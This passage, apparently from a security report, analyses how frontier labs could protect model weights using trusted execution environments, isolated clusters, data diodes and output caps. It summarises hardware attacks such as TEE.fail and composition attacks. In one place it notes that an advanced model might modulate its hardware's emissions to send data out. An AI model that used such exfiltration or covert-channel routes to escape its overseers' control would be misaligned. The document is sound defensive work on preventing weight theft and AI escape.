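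Comparable protection is harder to confirm for Google's and Amazon's own chips. It is unclear whether Google's TPUs can hide weights from Google in this way, and Amazon does not appear to have announced a TEE for its Trainium chips. Anthropic uses both kinds of chip, so it probably can't protect every copy of its weights with TEEs today.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a workaround for accelerators without a trusted execution environment (TEE). The machine can allow only the processor's TEE to communicate with the accelerator, or treat the whole virtual machine as the TEE. They warn that this is "not airtight", partly because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted. On AWS, the lab would also rely on its provider, because AWS's own hypervisor supplies the attestation for its TEEs.

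### Current products against RAND's conditions

RAND includes confidential computing in its SL4 list "when available" and sets three conditions:

- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights is created inside the TEE and stays there.
- The TEE runs only code that the lab has specified in advance, audited and signed, and that code outputs nothing except the model's response.

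The five-step design doesn't meet the condition on keys, because the key comes from an outside service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 effectively requires the key service to run inside the TEE. This is difficult in TEEs that have no permanent storage, because the service would have to keep the key in encrypted memory and never shut down. A lab that serves a model on thousands of machines also has to send the key from one TEE to the others, which the condition forbids if read strictly.

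Creating the key inside a TEE also does little good if unencrypted weights remain elsewhere. The lab would have to train the model in a TEE, or encrypt the finished weights and destroy the originals.

Labs can meet part of the condition on code today. A lab can write a small program for the TEE, publish the source and use a build process that gives the same result every time, so that anyone can rebuild the program and confirm that it matches the one in use. The software and firmware underneath are harder to audit. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the public information about NVIDIA's system as fragmented and incomplete. Only one component, the GPU kernel module, was open source, and the paper could offer only informed speculation about some of the others. RAND adds that popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict review because it depends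 on so much outside code.

No current NVIDIA product is known to meet the condition on physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that GPU TEEs lacked protection against them, and Thiergart and colleagues found in March 2026 that commercial products still excluded physical attacks from the threats they cover. Thiergart's group also found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the processor's TEE to isolate their memory and verify their code.

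For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator that can block the host from accessing its memory without help from the processor. It would have its own identity and keys, encrypt its links to other accelerators, resist tampering and run only authorized code. They warn that these features take years to develop, so labs have to request them while chip makers are still planning a new generation.

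### Attacks with a device on the memory bus

A processor with a TEE encrypts data before sending it to the machine's memory modules. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat this protection by placing a small device, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot.

Battering RAM used an interposer that cost about $50. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the attack made several memory addresses point to the same physical location and used the overlap to extract secrets. WireTap cost under $1,000 and extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with older DDR4 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that TEE.fail had extended this kind of attack to current servers with DDR5 memory.

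*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack setup built from second-hand equipment for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The researchers used theirs to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors.

TEE.fail exploits a weakness in how these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognize repeated values without decrypting them and sometimes work out a key from the pattern. Intel's older TEE for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version can protect a terabyte.

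The attack on attestation is the most serious for model weights. Chuang and colleagues could use a key from one genuine Intel machine to forge attestations on any processor. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran GPU workloads without TEE protection. If a lab's key service accepted such a forgery, it would send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights.

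An attacker could extract the attestation key from a server they bought themselves, so guards at the provider's data center don't help if the lab's key service accepts any genuine Intel processor. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure buildings, or verifying each machine's location. Some blockchain projects are already adopting these measures.

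If only processors on an approved list are accepted, the attacker has to tamper with a machine that contains one. Chuang and colleagues also modified the operating system on their test machine, so a technician repeating the attack would probably need help from someone with administrative control of the host, such as a provider engineer or a hacker. A state that gives an operation top priority could plausibly arrange both physical and administrative access.

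Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope and don't plan to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for new hardware to solve the problem isn't realistic, and notes that guarded cloud data centers are better protected than other locations.

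With confidential computing, a lab still has to trust the cloud provider for physical security. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that under AMD's design, customers don't have to trust the operator of the hypervisor but do have to trust the host of the running hardware, and these are usually the same company. The trusted execution environment is meant to keep out an engineer who logs in remotely, but it relies on the provider to stop anyone from attaching a device to a running machine.

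TEE.fail got around the GPU's protection through the CPU, without reading GPU memory, which is harder to reach. This is why Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that don't depend on a CPU.

Some attacks on TEEs need no physical access. Unmitigated Risk lists several, including CacheWarp, which broke AMD's protection through software in 2023, and HyperTheft, which extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted memory in 2024. In February 2025 Google reported a weakness that let attackers load malicious low-level code on AMD processors. Chip makers can patch many such flaws, but new ones have appeared often enough that an OC5 attacker may well know of one that isn't public.

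### Leaks from permitted operations

Even a TEE that runs only approved operations can leak weights if an attacker can combine those operations freely. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack.

Suppose an accelerator may multiply an input by a matrix of weights and may also send a result to the host. A model needs both operations. If the input is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, however, the result is one row of the matrix:

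(0, 1, 0, …, 0) × W = the second row of W

An attacker who can send each result straight to the host could read a 10,000-row matrix in 10,000 multiplications. Every operation would be legitimate, so checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, current products have no protection against this. They consider two approaches promising. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, the accelerator's firmware checks the whole sequence of tasks, and the main processor cannot access the protected memory. The host could then run the model's normal sequence but could not stop it halfway to collect an intermediate result.

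The alternative is to combine many operations into a few large programs, called fused kernels, and verify that they cannot leak the weights, alone or together. A lab can do this without waiting for a chip maker, but it makes the software more complex.

Both approaches suit a public service, which repeats the same calculations for every request, but they are a poor fit for research, where people constantly write new code. RAND gives two examples of research tools that seem harmless but could reveal a whole model over many runs. One reads a single weight at a time, and the other lets a researcher run the model with any measure of error they choose.

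### How much it slows the model down

The best recent measurements of how confidential computing affects speed come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Asad and Grunseid, who both work at Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with the protection on and off. They did not measure security.

| Work | Slowdown |
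|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, with tuned software | Under 1% |
| Serving a 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs, tuned | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% |
| The same eight GPUs, with short answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Serving on one GPU, with standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10% to 13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | About 24% |

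Confidential computing hardly slows the arithmetic inside a GPU. Most of the delay comes from communication. Each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, standard serving software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation. This added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.51 milliseconds and cut the server's output by a third. Bundling the commands avoids most of this delay.

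Confidential computing also slows traffic between GPUs by roughly 10% to 18%, and software can't remove this slowdown. It matters most for short answers, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing a prompt and much less while generating the reply.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises that customers can move any model into a TEE without changing its code, but the table shows that a customer who changes nothing can lose more than a third of the output. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that the company kept 98% of normal performance in its own test, which agrees with Asad and Grunseid's results for tuned software.

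Loading a model takes longer too. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second from the processor to a protected GPU, compared with 51.6 without protection. If eight GPUs each load 175 gigabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro in parallel at those speeds, loading takes about 50 seconds instead of 3.4. That delay is minor for a machine that then runs for days.

Training is harder to protect because the chips must keep exchanging their results. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training steps on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. In the method they studied, *n* GPUs share their results in 2(*n* − 1) rounds, each with encryption and decryption, so four GPUs need 6 rounds and eight need 14. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the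 slowdown for GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times.

The Blackwell results are far better, probably because of newer hardware and better software, but they cover only one server, and training a frontier model takes thousands. Normally, data can move directly between a GPU's memory and the network. Asad and Grunseid explain that NVIDIA's protection blocks this, so the data has to pass through the processors at both ends. They did not measure the delay this adds. A new standard called TDISP could restore the direct path once the hardware and drivers support it.

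For now, TEEs are practical for serving models but unproven for training them at full scale. Labs that split prompt reading and answer writing between servers may also see larger slowdowns than those in the table, because this setup relies on the same direct path.

### Hardware that never releases the weights

Today's TEEs can run any software the customer approves, including software that copies the weights out. RAND's proposed SL5 module, modeled on devices that protect secret keys, would have no function for copying the weights out.

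Besides running the model, the module could fine-tune it within limits. The limits are part of the hardware, so an attacker can't remove them by getting malicious software signed. A tamper-proof enclosure protects the module against advanced physical attacks.

The secure weight module still seems to be at the proposal stage. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts which areas of AI security were most important. Confidential computing came fourth and a secure weight module eighth. The report describes the module as something the field still has to design and build.

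Size is one obstacle. A device that protects keys can be a single card, but a frontier model needs at least eight accelerators and possibly dozens. The module would have to be a sealed rack or a group of sealed units with encrypted links between them. If a part failed, technicians couldn't open the unit to replace it and would have to erase and swap the whole unit. RAND also leaves open how labs would copy weights to new modules and keep them synchronized during training.

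Even a perfect module would have to return the model's outputs, and each output reveals a little about the weights. RAND cites researchers who recovered one layer from each of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. RAND's experts' opinions on whether anyone could extract a whole model this way ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

### The Weight Custody Manifest

A more immediate step is to standardize how labs decide which machines may receive a key. In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this purpose. It is mainly for labs whose customers want to run the labs' models on their own infrastructure, but labs that rent cloud servers face the same problem.

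*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a protected program gets the key to a model's weights. The program requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The processor, and the GPU if required, signs an attestation that includes the challenge, so an attacker can't reuse an old attestation. The broker checks the signatures and confirms that the certificates haven't been revoked, then encrypts the key for that program. The lab can later withdraw access, but this can't recover weights that have already been copied.

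The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program as one ordinary program, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key, so it doesn't test any of this on real chips. The 91 checks in the test suite also use synthetic certificates and don't verify GPU signatures. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud.

The standard also can't distinguish an attestation key in legitimate use from one an attacker has extracted from a chip. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers users to the research on physical attacks. The manifest could make key release more consistent between clouds, but it doesn't protect against TEE.fail.

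### Which shared parts it protects

The table assumes that the lab uses accelerators with TEEs, runs its own key service and accepts only listed processors.

| Shared part | What confidential computing prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and hypervisor | Someone who takes over the hypervisor reading the weights in memory | Side channels, which NVIDIA leaves out of scope, and flaws in the TEE |
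| Network and storage | An attacker reading the weights on the way to the TEE | Theft of encrypted files, in the hope of decrypting them later |
| Provider's key service | Nothing directly, but the lab no longer needs it for the weights | Flaws in the lab's own key service |
| Control plane | Altered software receiving the key | An approved but flawed program receiving the key |
| Provider's remote staff | Reading the weights with administrative tools | Use of an undisclosed flaw |
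| Technicians and buildings | Reading the weights from stolen memory modules or drives | Tampering with a running machine |

Confidential computing greatly improves security for a copy of the weights used to serve the model. An attacker with a stolen cloud signing key, or an engineer with full control of the host, could no longer simply copy the weights. The lab has to trust the chip makers instead, because a signing key stolen from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, or a hidden flaw in their products, could undermine trusted execution environments in every cloud that uses the affected chips.

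Confidential computing doesn't protect training checkpoints that the lab keeps unencrypted or copies on accelerators without a TEE. It also isn't enough for SL4 by itself. RAND states that SL4 requires at least a separate room for the lab's hardware, and doubts that a standard cloud service could provide the required isolation. The physical attacks of 2025 support the requirement for a separate room, since a TEE's security depends on the physical security of its location.

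## Dedicated sites and isolated clusters

RAND treats a separate room as the minimum for SL4. This would be a modest request from the largest labs, since Anthropic and OpenAI already use entire campuses that other companies built mainly for them. A campus with one tenant avoids some risks of a shared hall, such as technicians who come in to repair another customer's machines. Whether it is also isolated depends on how the owner manages and connects it.

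### Campuses built mainly for one lab

Project Rainier is Amazon's group of data centers for Anthropic, with a large site in New Carlisle, Indiana. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a profile based partly on satellite images and permits, 18 buildings were running there by October 2026, with computers that could draw about 1,037 megawatts. Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. OODA Loop, relaying a news report, says the complex was built exclusively to train and run Anthropic's models.

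Although the site is dedicated, AWS apparently manages it through the same systems as its shared cloud. Amazon calls Rainier an "EC2 UltraCluster", and EC2 is the service through which any AWS customer rents machines, so Anthropic's requests presumably go through the ordinary control plane. AWS's network also connects the machines across data centers. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Rainier spans Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, and that most of its chips do inference (running a trained model to produce answers). If those answers go to the public, the sites need a permanent connection to the outside.

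At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, more companies stand between the lab and the hardware. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that eight buildings are running there, with 824 megawatts for chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Siegler, a technology commentator quoting press reports, names the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital as the site's owners. Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years and to lease the computing power to OpenAI. Crusoe (2025) names a third investor, Primary Digital Infrastructure, and the land is part of a campus that belongs to another company, Lancium.

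OpenAI reaches these machines through Oracle's general cloud. Oladimeji (2025) reported in *Crusoe's Abilene Data Center Campus id Officially Live* that Oracle Cloud Infrastructure was using the first two buildings for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Crusoe would build two more buildings and a power plant next to the campus for Microsoft, a project OpenAI had declined.

| | New Carlisle | Abilene |
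|---|---|---|
| Lab that uses it | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Owner of the chips | Amazon | Oracle |
| Who runs the buildings | Amazon | Not Oracle, according to Epoch AI; most likely Crusoe |
| Cloud service it belongs to | AWS | Oracle Cloud Infrastructure |
| Published evidence of a separate control plane | None | None |

Companies rarely publish details of their security, so the last row doesn't prove that there is no separation. But both campuses belong to a general cloud service, and the simplest reading is that they are dedicated sites rather than isolated clusters. If so, an attacker who stole a signing key or exploited a flaw in the provider's identity system would gain as much access at a private campus as in a shared hall.

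A dedicated campus also makes the weights easier to locate. Epoch AI dates the opening of individual buildings from their roofs, generators and parked cars. In a shared region, an attacker first has to find out which machines hold the weights. Losing that concealment is only a minor disadvantage against a state, which could recruit someone who knows.

### The architecture of the draft SL5 standard

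The SL5 Task Force, part of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, has published the most detailed public description of an isolated cluster for a whole lab. It wants labs to have the ability by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Its draft standard, version 0.1 of March 2026, acknowledges contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips.

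Thiergart and colleagues place one isolated zone inside another. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. It can include several data centers and even offices, joined by encrypted lines. Inside it are the Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them.

A researcher developing a new training method would work mostly in the outer zone, where they could write code and try it on less sensitive models. To run the code on the protected weights, they would have to submit it for testing and a cryptographic signature, because the machines in a Weight Enclave accept nothing unsigned. Nobody may program interactively inside the enclave, and results leaving it are subject to the output cap. Experiments that AI models design and run themselves also stay in the outer zone, on confined machines with few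 privileges.

The draft takes its building rules from ICD 705, the US directive for rooms where intelligence staff handle their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier, including where pipes and air ducts pass through. The rules forbid windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through two interlocking doors that admit only one person at a time. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. The rules also ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones.

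Radio shielding around the room keeps a listener outside from reading the machines' emissions. Racks in a Weight Enclave also have their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels over most of the radio spectrum, so that only one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets through. Thiergart and colleagues also call for shielded racks because an advanced model might deliberately vary the emissions of its own hardware to send messages out.

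Two devices from different makers encrypt all data sent between sites, one after the other, so an attacker who knows a flaw in one device must still defeat the second. Traffic that leaves a Weight Enclave's secure area also needs hardened, alarmed conduit, even if it is encrypted and only going to the next building.

The last barrier is the output cap, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. It works even if nobody notices the attack, provided the weights are much larger than the results that have to be sent out. A lab can keep legitimate traffic small by moving systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave and sending out only final answers.

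### What the rules would mean for today's campuses

Each Weight Enclave has to fit within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Data too large for the output cap has to be carried on encrypted drives. This is a small burden when serving a finished model, because a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro fits on one drive. A lab could carry a copy to each of Rainier's three states and run the copies independently.

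Training one model across several sites is much harder. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips combine their results at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, that happens 8,640 times a day, whereas a daily courier would allow it once. The obstacle is this frequency, not the size of each exchange, since the adjustments take up about as much space as the weights and would also fit on a drive. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts) might work with one exchange a day. They concede that training across sites may otherwise be infeasible under their rule.

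Existing buildings are another difficulty. IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only way. Amazon cools its New Carlisle site mostly with outside air, which requires large openings, but the draft calls for an unbroken shield. Shielded rooms can use metal vents that let air through and block radio waves, but installing them in a finished building this large would require major reconstruction. Abilene cools its chips with water in a closed loop, so it should need fewer air openings.

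Construction is a security risk. Crusoe said in May 2025 that about 3,000 people worked on the Abilene project each day, and it expected nearly 5,000 later. Any of them could have hidden a device in a wall or a power room, and a later search might miss it. A lab that wants a site to reach SL5 therefore has to control who builds it. Amazon plans 14 more buildings at New Carlisle, and Epoch AI expects them to be running by March 2028, so any decision to build them to this standard would have to come soon.

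### Questions the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. If a shielded rack is enough, the enclave can stand in the same hall as the lab's less sensitive systems, but if it needs its own building, the lab has to put up at least two.

The draft also permits areas with no connection to protected information in the same facility as the secure ones, so it doesn't require a separate building for the lab as a whole. On the reading most favorable to the hyperscalers, a provider could in principle wall off part of an ordinary data center, give it its own network and staff, and use the remaining halls for other customers.

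That reading also leaves open how separate power, cooling and fire suppression must be. The draft requires power conditioning because a computer's power draw varies with its work, and someone measuring the supply line might learn something from the variation. A neighbor on the same line would be well placed to measure it. Shared cooling is more of a danger to availability, because whoever can switch it off can shut the cluster down. Neither offers a fast way to copy terabytes, so a lab that worries only about theft could accept more sharing of these systems than one that also fears sabotage.

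The third gap is the security of long-distance links. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that any number of approved encryptors in series can protect such a link against the most capable states. Government contractors can buy devices that the National Security Agency certifies to a higher standard, but a private lab would need the government's cooperation to get them. The draft also leaves open how to provide backups for encryptors that cut the connection when they fail. Cutting the connection is the safe response, but it lets one broken device stop work at two sites.

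### RAND's design for serving models

The Task Force designed its architecture mainly for a lab that uses AI to do AI research. RAND's secure inference data center is narrower in scope and only runs trained models. In August 2026, RAND presented it as an SL5 design that organizations could build now with proven technologies.

The design relies on three techniques. The first, partitioning, divides the facility into parts that can exchange data only at a few defined points, so an attacker who takes over one part doesn't automatically control the others.

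At some of these points, the design uses data diodes, which let data pass in one direction only. A typical diode has a light source on one side of an optical fiber and a light sensor on the other. Nothing on the sensor's side can send light back, so no software flaw can reverse the flow. Because the receiver can't confirm that a message arrived, the sender has to add redundant data or send everything twice. A diode on the line for incoming prompts prevents an intruder from sending weights out along that line. The answers still need a way out, so defenses have to focus on the outgoing line.

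The third technique is to formally verify the rules by which the parts communicate. Engineers specify what a component may do and prove mathematically that it does nothing else, whatever the input. Such proofs are practical only for small components, which is one reason RAND wants single-purpose designs with minimal features, from the overall concept down to the circuits. Like AWS's proofs for its hypervisor, these proofs hold only if the assumptions about the hardware are correct.

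*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) shows how far designers can take this reduction. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young, a consultant, set out to protect an AI data center from a state. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent rather than a list of known attacks, removed every step and feature the facility could do without, and then constrained what remained. The resulting facility has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what anyone may bring in. It also works intermittently and tolerates delay, unlike a public service, which has to answer in seconds.

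Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside". This is directly relevant to shared clouds, which are general-purpose systems with many controls. The conclusion is the judgment of experienced designers after one exercise, not a measured result, but the reasoning is sound. Removing a feature prevents attackers from exploiting it, but a hyperscaler can't remove features that other customers use.

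RAND says its design is unsuitable for general use because of its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Labs often change their serving software to make models faster. With fixed software, they would have to forgo most of these gains or repeat the checks after each change.

A secure inference data center also can't protect a model already stolen from its training cluster. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes small pilot facilities of this kind, partly as emergency shelters for models whose importance becomes clear only after training. Moving a model to one would help only if the training site had been secure enough until the move.

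Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report, wrote in that essay that no existing facility or plan would allow frontier AI to be both fully used and defended against the most capable states. RAND's claim that its design can be built today is consistent with this, because the design rules out much of the AI's use. No one has yet published a design that reaches SL5 without limiting use to a similar degree.

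### Whether a hyperscaler could run an isolated cluster

RAND mentions the possibility of a boutique cloud service with enough isolation for SL4. A provider would build a cluster for one lab and run it apart from the rest of its cloud.

Hyperscalers have much of the necessary experience, since they already run air-gapped clouds for classified government work. The *SL5 Control Catalog* gives the SL5 draft's starting point as IL6, the Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information. A provider that meets IL6 would still have to add the shielded racks, the output caps and the restrictions on code.

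Amazon has another advantage because it designs its own chips, servers and buildings. It could include the memory protection and tamper resistance that the draft calls for in a future generation of Trainium, whereas a provider that buys accelerators has to persuade the manufacturer to add them.

The provider would have to install a complete copy of its control plane at the site, with its own accounts and signing keys. Updating that copy safely would work roughly as follows:

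1. The provider's engineers write an update in their usual offices.
2. Cleared staff bring it into a staging area with no connection to the cluster, by drive or through a data diode.
3. The lab, or a reviewer it trusts, inspects the source code, rebuilds the program and confirms that the two versions match.
4. Two authorized people sign the update, and the cluster installs it.

The third step is the hard one because a cloud's control plane consists of many large services, and a lab can't inspect all of that code thoroughly. A single customer doesn't need billing, public sign-up or most of the service catalog, so the provider could supply a stripped-down version of the control plane instead. Maintaining that version would be a separate job.

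Even a well-run boutique cluster would have much in common with the provider's other clouds.

| Part | Separate at the isolated cluster | Still shared |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane | The running copy, its accounts and signing keys | Source code, including flaws nobody has found |
| Machines | The hardware, from delivery onward | Chip designs, firmware, factories and shipping routes |
| People | Everyone on site | Engineers who write updates, and the managers above both groups |
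| Building | The secure area | Possibly power, cooling and fire suppression |
| Monitoring | Logs and alarms | Knowledge of attacks on other customers, which staff have to bring in |

The supply chain is the largest risk that isolation does not reduce. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found neither existing data centers nor the labs could keep a state from stealing weights. The report also warned that many generators, transformers and other critical parts come from China. A dedicated campus uses the same parts. Thiergart and colleagues call for inspections, approved manufacturers and several suppliers "where feasible", but a lab that needs hundreds of thousands of advanced accelerators has few makers to choose from.

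Isolation makes a hidden flaw much harder to use for theft. In an ordinary cloud, malicious code in a network card could contact its developers, receive instructions and send back data in small pieces. In an isolated cluster, it has to work without outside help, in a system its developers may never have seen, and still get the weights past the output cap. The flaw remains almost as useful for sabotage, since destroying data doesn't require sending anything out.

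Nevo doubts that companies will build such facilities without the US government. A lab bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals its model, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. Nevo wants the government to own full-scale SL5 sites and have private partners help run them, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. A hyperscaler could be such a partner, though it is less clear that anyone would order an isolated cluster than that a hyperscaler could run one.

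### The security drawbacks of isolation

Isolation can make some parts of security worse, for example by slowing software repairs. Microsoft blocked access through three serious cloud flaws within about three days of hearing about them. If staff have to carry each update into an isolated cluster, inspect it and sign it, the same repair might take three weeks, during which anyone who could reach the flaw could use it.

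A flaw in a cloud's public login page is urgent because anyone on the internet can try to exploit it. Far fewer people can reach a flaw in a Weight Enclave, since an attacker would need to be in the room already or get an attack through one of the permitted inputs. The urgent repairs are therefore those to components that handle outside data, such as the encryptors and the software that receives prompts. RAND's approach of keeping these components small and proving them correct should reduce the number of repairs, but a lab still needs a fast procedure for the rest.

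Fast patching mostly helps against criminal groups, which often rely on flaws that are already public. A shared cloud that installs updates in days may be safer against them than a neglected private cluster. Slower patching is a worthwhile trade for fewer ways in and out when the attacker is a state with its own supply of unknown flaws.

A second drawback is that a small team replaces the hyperscaler's very large one. A single site might have a few dozen security staff and perhaps one person who understands the storage software well. If that person leaves, the site loses that expertise, and if they work for a foreign state, their colleagues may not know the software well enough to notice tampering.

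The provider can make up for part of this loss. Its large team can still write and test the software, and the site's staff can bring in descriptions of new attacks every day. The cluster can also send its logs to the provider's main security team, whose specialists can look for intruders, but an attacker could hide outgoing data in those logs. The logs therefore have to count against the output cap, so the site can send summaries but not full logs.

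Unusual equipment can introduce new mistakes. According to the NIST text quoted in the SL5 draft, using different technologies adds complexity and may lead to errors and unauthorized settings. For example, two encryptors from different makers need two sets of keys, updates and expertise. A first isolated cluster would therefore probably be less secure than its design suggests, which is a good argument for starting with pilots.

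Attackers have also crossed air gaps. In 2008 an infected flash drive brought malware into US military networks, including classified ones. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, got into an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection, probably on USB drives. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Nevo's list of threats to AI systems, taken from RAND, includes digital access to air-gapped networks.

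Stuxnet shows that a determined state can get a program into an isolated site, but it is weaker evidence that a state could get weights out. Stuxnet was about half a megabyte and could do its damage without sending anything back. A copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 bits is about 11 million times larger and would have to be sent out of the site. An air gap with an output cap should therefore protect better against theft than against sabotage.

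The draft standard weakens this protection at one point. Because its output cap blocks large transfers, any full copy of the weights has to leave a Weight Enclave on a drive. Couriers would carry the drive, so an attacker could target it in transit instead of attacking the building. The drive is encrypted, but its key is small enough that an intruder inside the enclave could send it out under any practical output cap. An attacker who also had a copy of the drive could then decrypt the weights.

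A lab can make weights much harder to steal in transit by encrypting each shipment with a new key that exists only in tamper-resistant hardware at the two sites. The hardware deletes the key after the transfer, and two people stay with the drive throughout. The lab can also make fewer trips, since a finished model needs to reach each serving site only once.

Incoming drives need a different precaution, because they bring software and training data from less secure places. Data diodes can replace many of these drives, which removes the risk of someone carrying extra data back out on them, but the incoming data can still be unsafe. The draft therefore calls for holding all outside data in a separate staging area until automated checks clear it, with people reviewing anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues admit that even the best available checks can't catch everything a sophisticated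 attacker might plant in data for AI models. A lab that trains new models has to keep importing such data, while a cluster that serves one fixed model can block nearly everything except prompts.

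## Serving customers from an isolated cluster

The largest AI products have more than a billion users, who type whatever they like and expect an answer within seconds, but an isolated cluster lets very little data leave. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard resolves this conflict by allowing no publicly accessible components in the SL5 Network. RAND's SL5 design for serving models doesn't suit general use either. RAND's 2024 benchmarks do allow connections for production use, but only from a system with an output cap, which limits how many customers the system can serve.

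### How many answers fit under the cap

At SL4, RAND wants hardware to limit the total output of all of a protected system's connections to a small share of the weights' size per year. It gives 5% as an example and says that choosing the right figure needs more research. For weights of 2 terabytes, 5% is 100 gigabytes a year:

100 billion bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3,170 bytes per second

A model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 200,000 entries, identifying each token takes 17.6 bits, or 2.2 bytes, so the cap allows about 1,440 tokens per second, however many accelerators the system contains. At 50 tokens per second for each reply, the system can send 29 replies at once. Over a day, it can send about 250,000 replies of 500 tokens each.

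A popular service needs far more. A commenter on the LessWrong post *text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) put OpenAI's traffic from software developers at 8.64 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, not counting ChatGPT. The commenter guessed that about a tenth of such traffic is output, which would be 10 million tokens per second, or about 7,000 times the allowance. Images are even harder to serve, since a single 1-megabyte image would use five minutes of the whole system's allowance.

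In return, the cap makes theft over the network very slow. Copying out 2 terabytes would take 20 years under the cap, compared with about 27 minutes over an uncapped 10-gigabit connection.

But a thief may not need all 2 terabytes. RAND says models still work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight. Many models also consist of specialized parts, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous abilities. It therefore advises labs to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their real size. That seems reasonable, since Brown and Mazeika found in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that attackers could compress weights up to 16 times with little loss if they optimized for theft rather than for immediate use.

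The table applies RAND's various limits to a 2-terabyte model, with and without this discount.

| Limit | Rate | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time to send 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 example: one server, 400 kilobytes an hour | 110 bytes per second | 570 years | 57 years |
| SL3 example: 50 researchers, 1 gigabyte a month each | 19 kilobytes per second | 3.3 years | 4 months |
| SL4 example: 5% of the weights a year | 3.2 kilobytes per second | 20 years | 2 years |
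| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month | 19 kilobytes per second | 3.3 years | 4 months |
| No cap, 10-gigabit connection | 1.25 gigabytes per second | 27 minutes | under 3 minutes |

RAND describes the rate in the first row as about 100 bits per second, but 400 kilobytes an hour is about 110 bytes, or 890 bits, per second. RAND offers the researchers' quotas as a way to keep output below about 1% of the weights a year, which is 20 gigabytes here, but if all 50 researchers used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would leave the cluster.

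The SL5 limit is a fixed amount rather than a percentage, so it is looser than the SL4 limit for a model of this size. The two would be equal for weights of 12 terabytes. But the SL5 limit also covers drives and paper, and several people have to approve each transfer. RAND's levels are cumulative, so the 5% limit on network connections still applies at SL5.

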